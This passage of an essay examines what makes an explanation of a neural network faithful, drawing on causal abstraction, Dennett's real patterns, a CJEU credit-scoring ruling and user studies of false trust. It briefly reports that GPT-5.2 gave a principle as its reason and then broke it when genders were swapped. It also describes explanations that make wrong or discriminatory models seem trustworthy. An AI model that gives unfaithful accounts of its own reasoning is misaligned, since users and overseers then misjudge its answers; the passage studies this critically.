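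The problem is serious when two accounts assign incompatible roles to the same state. More swaps can sometimes distinguish between them, as (4, 5, 9) does for the adding network. If the accounts agree on every swap that anyone can make with a reasonable map, the evidence doesn't favour either, and someone who still says "it added the first two numbers first" is choosing that account because it is familiar.

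### Whether short accounts exist at all

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that large models may be too complex for short accounts of how they work. Some of the best support comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who call the complexity behind even simple responses their most consistent finding. They think a faithful description of the model's mechanisms would need an overwhelmingly large graph. A graph for one short prompt can have millions of connections. Removing the less important nodes cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

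The objection is strong against a short account of everything a model does. It is weaker against an account of one answer, because causal abstraction lets an account ignore most of the network. The claim that the model reached "Austin" partly through Texas is short, and the size of the full graph doesn't make it false. Dropping "partly" is risky, because if the ignored parts also influence the answer, the account will lead to wrong predictions when someone changes them.

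In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that when a network does well on inputs it has never seen, people can understand the algorithm it has learned. They call this conjecture the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, and argue that research into networks' mechanisms can't succeed unless it is true.

The argument is that a network can handle new cases only by using regularities in its training data. Regularities make shorter descriptions possible. For an ideal pendulum, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of measurements. A network that had only memorised its examples would contain no such structure, but one that generalises must contain some, and a good explanation would reveal it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require such an explanation to produce correct outputs and its intermediate stages to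 closely match the activations in the network's corresponding layers.

This makes it plausible that a description much shorter than the full list of weights exists, but not that people could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that compressing something doesn't always make it clearer, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. A description a thousand times shorter than a large model's weights could still be far too long for anyone to follow.

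The imperceptible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are a harder case for the conjecture, because they generalise to new photographs although people can't see them. A defender could reply that the algorithm may still be understandable if it combines the patterns in a simple way. People could then follow the steps without knowing what the patterns are, but an explanation such as "it detected pattern 12 and then pattern 40" is not much like one that mentions ears and a nose.

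The addition case fits the conjecture better. The model can add pairs of two-digit numbers and uses the same step in tables and references, so it has learned more than a list of answers. Its method takes only a few sentences to describe, and people can follow it without special training. But they had to examine the network to discover it, because most of them learned a method at school that involves carrying, and the model described that method too.

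## Whether a good explanation has to describe the mechanism

When a pupil adds 36 and 59, their own description of carrying the 1 is usually enough to explain how they did it. If people can explain themselves without describing their brains, perhaps an explanation of a neural network doesn't have to describe the network's computation either.

### Reasons without neurons

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman called Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank offers to show her the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, and to let her watch the numbers pass through it. This doesn't help Lucie, who wants to know whether the problem was her low income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

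Cappelen and Dever point out that people have always explained and justified their decisions without knowing anything about their neurons. They conclude that explaining a decision doesn't require knowing a system's internal structure, and are tempted to conclude that such knowledge is irrelevant. In their view, what a system's states mean depends on things outside it, such as how people trained it and what they use it for. A credit-scoring program's output of 550 means poor credit because the training cases came with scores from human credit assessors. With other training data, the same program might have learned to predict people's favourite films.

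People can explain their decisions without knowing about their neurons, but their explanations may still be false. The shoppers who were shown identical stockings, for example, readily gave the knit as a reason for their choice. Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of the 1986 paper on back-propagation, said in 2018 that asking people to explain a decision forces them to make up a story. This is too sweeping, since people described their choices of rental homes quite accurately. Still, the comparison with people could also be a reason to distrust both their explanations of themselves and human-style explanations of neural networks.

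A network's internal structure may still matter. Facts about training may determine what a state means, but not whether that state affected Lucie's score. Lucie doesn't need to see the weights, but she is asking what caused her score. To answer her, someone has to remove the late payments from her file and run the network again, or find out in some other way what the score depended on.

Some explanations make no claim about causes. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity is a good reason for the tax, but the legislators may have passed it because they owned shares in bottled-water companies. Philosophers call the first a *normative reason*, which counts in favour of an act, and the second a *motivating reason*, which leads a person to act. *Justifiability and AI* uses this distinction to argue for algorithms whose decisions people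 can justify, which it treats as a separate goal from explaining them.

A bank could justify refusing Lucie a loan by showing that her income wouldn't cover the repayments, even if the network had marked her down for her taste in films. This would be a good justification even though it wouldn't describe the mechanism. But if the bank told her that the network had refused her because of her income, that would be false, and a better-paid job might not help her next application.

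### The charge of a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. In 2018, for example, a UK House of Lords committee opposed using any AI system that substantially affects people's lives unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this delayed the use of deep networks. Judges and loan officers give reasons for their decisions, but these don't describe what happened in their brains and may leave out a hunch or the effect of an applicant's clothes. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that if a few sentences about beliefs, aims and evidence can justify a human decision, the same kind of explanation should be enough for an algorithm's.

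Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people ask less of human decision-makers than of machines because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide, as Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society. If they are right, people may trust human explanations too much, which is not a reason to trust machines as much.

There are also good reasons to expect more from explanations of machines. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the system relied on a single sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply is accurate in a sense, but it leaves out that fact.

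People also look for a mechanism when human behaviour goes wrong, for example when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But engineers can inspect and change a machine far more easily than doctors can a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what it does. This argument applies less directly to neural networks, because nobody chose their weights by hand. Still, a bank can easily rerun its network on a thousand altered versions of an application, which it can't do with a loan officer, so it is reasonable to demand more checks on the network.

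### What supports a person's reasons

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill grants that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this makes them equally acceptable as decision-makers. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments and work in much the same way in everyone. Networks change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. People's prejudices are fairly predictable, but a network's discrimination may take new forms and be hidden in new ways, so a plausible explanation could disguise it.

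Shared biology also helps explain why "because of the ears and the nose" is informative when a person says it. Listeners can assume the speaker sees a dog much as they do, and wouldn't call it a frog after a change too small to see. They can't assume this about an image network. Language models learn from human writing and so share many human associations, but they don't necessarily reach their answers the way people do. Scott Hill's argument, however, doesn't always require an account of the mechanism. Auditors can find many kinds of discrimination by changing the inputs and comparing the outputs, though they may miss kinds they haven't thought to test for.

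Human decision-makers are also accountable. An official who gives a bad reason may face further questions, an appeal or dismissal. A network can't be held accountable in these ways, but the organisation that uses it can be accountable. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, therefore argues that public agencies should keep the existing human standard of explanation when they use AI. The agency would remain fully responsible for the decision, and people could question it in ordinary language. But accountability doesn't make an explanation true, and the agency can't honestly say why the network refused an application unless it has found out what the refusal depended on.

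An invented reason can also become a real one if it shapes what the person does later, although it still isn't the reason for the original choice. In follow-ups to the experiments on choice blindness, people who had explained a choice they never made tended to pick that face when they saw the pair again. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues misled people about their own ratings of a policy statement, and many then defended the opposite view. The change was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it. Social pressure probably has a similar effect, since a manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience can expect criticism if she then hires someone with even less.

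An explanation from a separate program doesn't affect the network it describes. If LIME gives the wrong reason for a refused loan, the network will keep making decisions as before. A language model's explanation of itself can influence its later answers, because the explanation stays in the conversation and the model processes it when answering the next question. This influence is normally limited to that conversation. When researchers swapped the genders in the question about the self-driving car, GPT-5.2 broke the principle it had cited. People would expect a person who stated such a principle to follow it both times, and they may mistakenly expect the same of a model.

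### Patterns without matching parts

Zerilli and colleagues based their proposal on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of the *intentional stance*. Someone can try to predict a chess computer's next move from its electronics, from the design of its program, or by treating it as a player who wants to win and chooses sensible moves. The last method is the intentional stance, and it is often the only practical one. Dennett once heard a programmer say that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, even though no such rule was written in the program.

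In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a description like this can be true because it captures a real pattern. A pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail. Suppose 900 black and white dots form a row of bars. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 binary digits. If nine dots are the wrong colour, ten digits are enough to give the position of each, so 90 digits and a short description of the bars describe the whole picture. If half the dots are wrong at random, a list of exceptions is longer than a list of all the dots, and there is no longer a pattern to use.

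On this view, "it said dog because of the ears and the nose" could be true of the network Robin Hill imagines, even though that network has no node for "wet nose". The explanation would have to predict the network's answers to many pictures, including some with different ears or noses, and do so much more simply than a description of the network's units could. It could make a few mistakes and still capture a real pattern.

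The main difficulty is that two systems can show the same pattern for different reasons. Suppose a second chess program always makes the same moves as the first, but looks up each one in a table. Both bring the queen out early. If the first program compares several possible moves before choosing one, an explanation that describes this comparison is true of the first program and false of the second. Predicting a system's behaviour can therefore support a claim about dependence, but it isn't enough to establish the steps. A defender of Dennett could also require the pattern to predict the effects of internal interventions. The view would then require much the same evidence as causal abstraction.

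A pattern may also fail when circumstances change, for instance when two features that had always occurred together start to appear separately.

### Useful falsehoods

Another defence of high-level explanations accepts that they are partly false. Physicists often treat gas molecules as points that don't attract one another. This is false, but it gives accurate predictions at low pressures and helps people understand gases. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) applies this idea to neural networks, and Will Fleisher defended a similar view in 2022.

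Philosophers have traditionally held that an explanation has to be true. Páez argues that understanding doesn't have the same requirement, so a surrogate model can help someone understand a network without being entirely faithful to it. The best surrogate also depends on who will use it, because doctors and parole officers don't have a computer scientist's expertise and shouldn't be expected to acquire it.

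Part of Páez's case is now out of date. Páez held that nobody could truthfully explain a deep network's individual decisions, partly because training involves randomness and partly because nobody could trace the results through the hidden layers. But randomness in training doesn't prevent researchers from studying the finished network, and they have since traced some of these paths, including the one from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Since a true explanation is sometimes available, a false one can't be justified just by claiming that true ones are impossible.

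It is harder to say which falsehoods are acceptable. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre of the universe and still predicted the positions of the planets well. Páez acknowledges that if explanations don't have to be true, it is hard to deny that Ptolemy's theory was a genuine explanation. Some philosophers respond that an explanation's central claims must be true, and only the less important ones may be false. The gas model meets this condition because moving molecules do cause the pressure. A surrogate that leaves out a feature with little influence may also meet it, but one that names a defendant's age when the system used race would not, even if its predictions were nearly always right.

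The people who use an idealisation also need to know when it fails. Physicists can measure a gas at high pressure and see that the simple model no longer works. A loan applicant usually can't test the bank's surrogate, so the bank would have to say which applicants the surrogate describes accurately.

### What the explanation is for

How much an explanation has to say about the mechanism depends on what people want to do with it. A European court considered this after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that EU data protection law requires, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

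Another Austrian court then asked the EU Court of Justice what such an explanation must contain. The EU court ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their personal data it used. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which will weigh the interests on each side, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

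The company doesn't have to disclose its algorithm. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the EU Court of Justice suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation describes how the result depends on the data, which doesn't require describing internal states. But it has to be true. If it cited the customer's income when the score had depended on her address, she would have nothing useful to challenge.

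Other purposes require more of an explanation. Engineers repairing a network that gives a wrong answer may need to find the internal state responsible. Knowing the steps a network follows would also help people predict what it will do in situations unlike any they have tested, because two procedures that agree on familiar inputs may differ on new ones.

A scientist who wants to learn about nature may need more than a faithful account of a network's steps. Suppose a network accurately predicts which pneumonia patients will die, and gives lower risks to patients with asthma. An explanation that includes this pattern is faithful to the network. It may also be true of the hospital's records, if doctors gave the patients with asthma more intensive treatment. But a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and sent patients with asthma home, would put them in danger. The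 network's accuracy doesn't rule out this mistake, because the network is accurate about patients who received the extra treatment, so the doctor also needs evidence about the disease itself.

Cappelen and Dever raise a similar problem about a network that seems to detect stop signs. The network may respond to a complicated visual property that happened to accompany stop signs in its training pictures. Two networks trained on the same pictures can also respond to different properties. A faithful explanation of one network would then describe the property it uses, which might reveal little about stop signs.

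Language models can succeed at a task while misunderstanding why their actions work. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) compared models' actions with their explanations in two tasks. In one, the models chose settings for a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for a computer. In the other, they chose settings for training a neural network. An explanation counted as correct if the cause it named matched the measured changes. In the compiler task, where the models could observe little of what determined the result, successful actions were 31 percentage points more common than correct explanations. In the training task, where they could observe much more, correct explanations were 30 percentage points more common than successful actions.

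The overall difference of 61 points is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 33 to 91), and two tasks are too few to establish how common the pattern is. But the explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader couldn't use coherence to judge whether the model was right about the cause or whether its advice would work.

### What convincing explanations do to users

Many people read an explanation to help them decide whether to accept an answer. Researchers tested the effect of this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), in which participants had a personal stake in judging a language model's answers correctly. The measure was

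false trust = (wrong answers judged correct) / (all answers judged correct)

Participants judged more answers to be correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was particularly high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against. Even then, participants judged 57.3 per cent of the answers to be correct, and 40.9 per cent of those were wrong, so they accepted a wrong answer in about 23 per cent of all cases. That rate depends on how many wrong answers the researchers included, so the comparison between kinds of explanation is more informative than the rate.

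Explanatory material can increase trust without describing how a model decides. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a model built to judge students' academic success using only race and gender, although much more informative data, such as grades, were available. Participants who saw the most explanatory material agreed with and trusted the model more than those who saw the least. None of the material gave insight into the model's workings or possible biases. The few participants with concerns couldn't correctly identify what was wrong with the model.

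*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes earlier research that may explain this result. People treated the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite other studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

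Faithful explanations might prevent some of these mistakes. Participants in the experiment on academic success would probably have objected if they had known that the model used only race and gender. But these studies did not compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones, so they can't show how much faithfulness helps. A faithful explanation could also persuade people of a false conclusion, if the model had reached it by reasoning that sounds sensible.

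Some explanations help people judge an answer without describing how the model reached it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tested a fact-checking system's explanations, which picked out relevant parts of the evidence and related them to the system's verdict or level of certainty. People who saw them relied on wrong advice no more than people who saw no explanation. But in earlier studies, summaries written to resemble human reasoning persuaded people of wrong conclusions.

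One likely reason for the difference is that users can compare an extract with its source and judge whether it supports the verdict, even if the system reached that verdict in some other way. This protection is limited because a system could quote evidence out of context or leave out evidence against its verdict, and users who read only the extracts couldn't tell.
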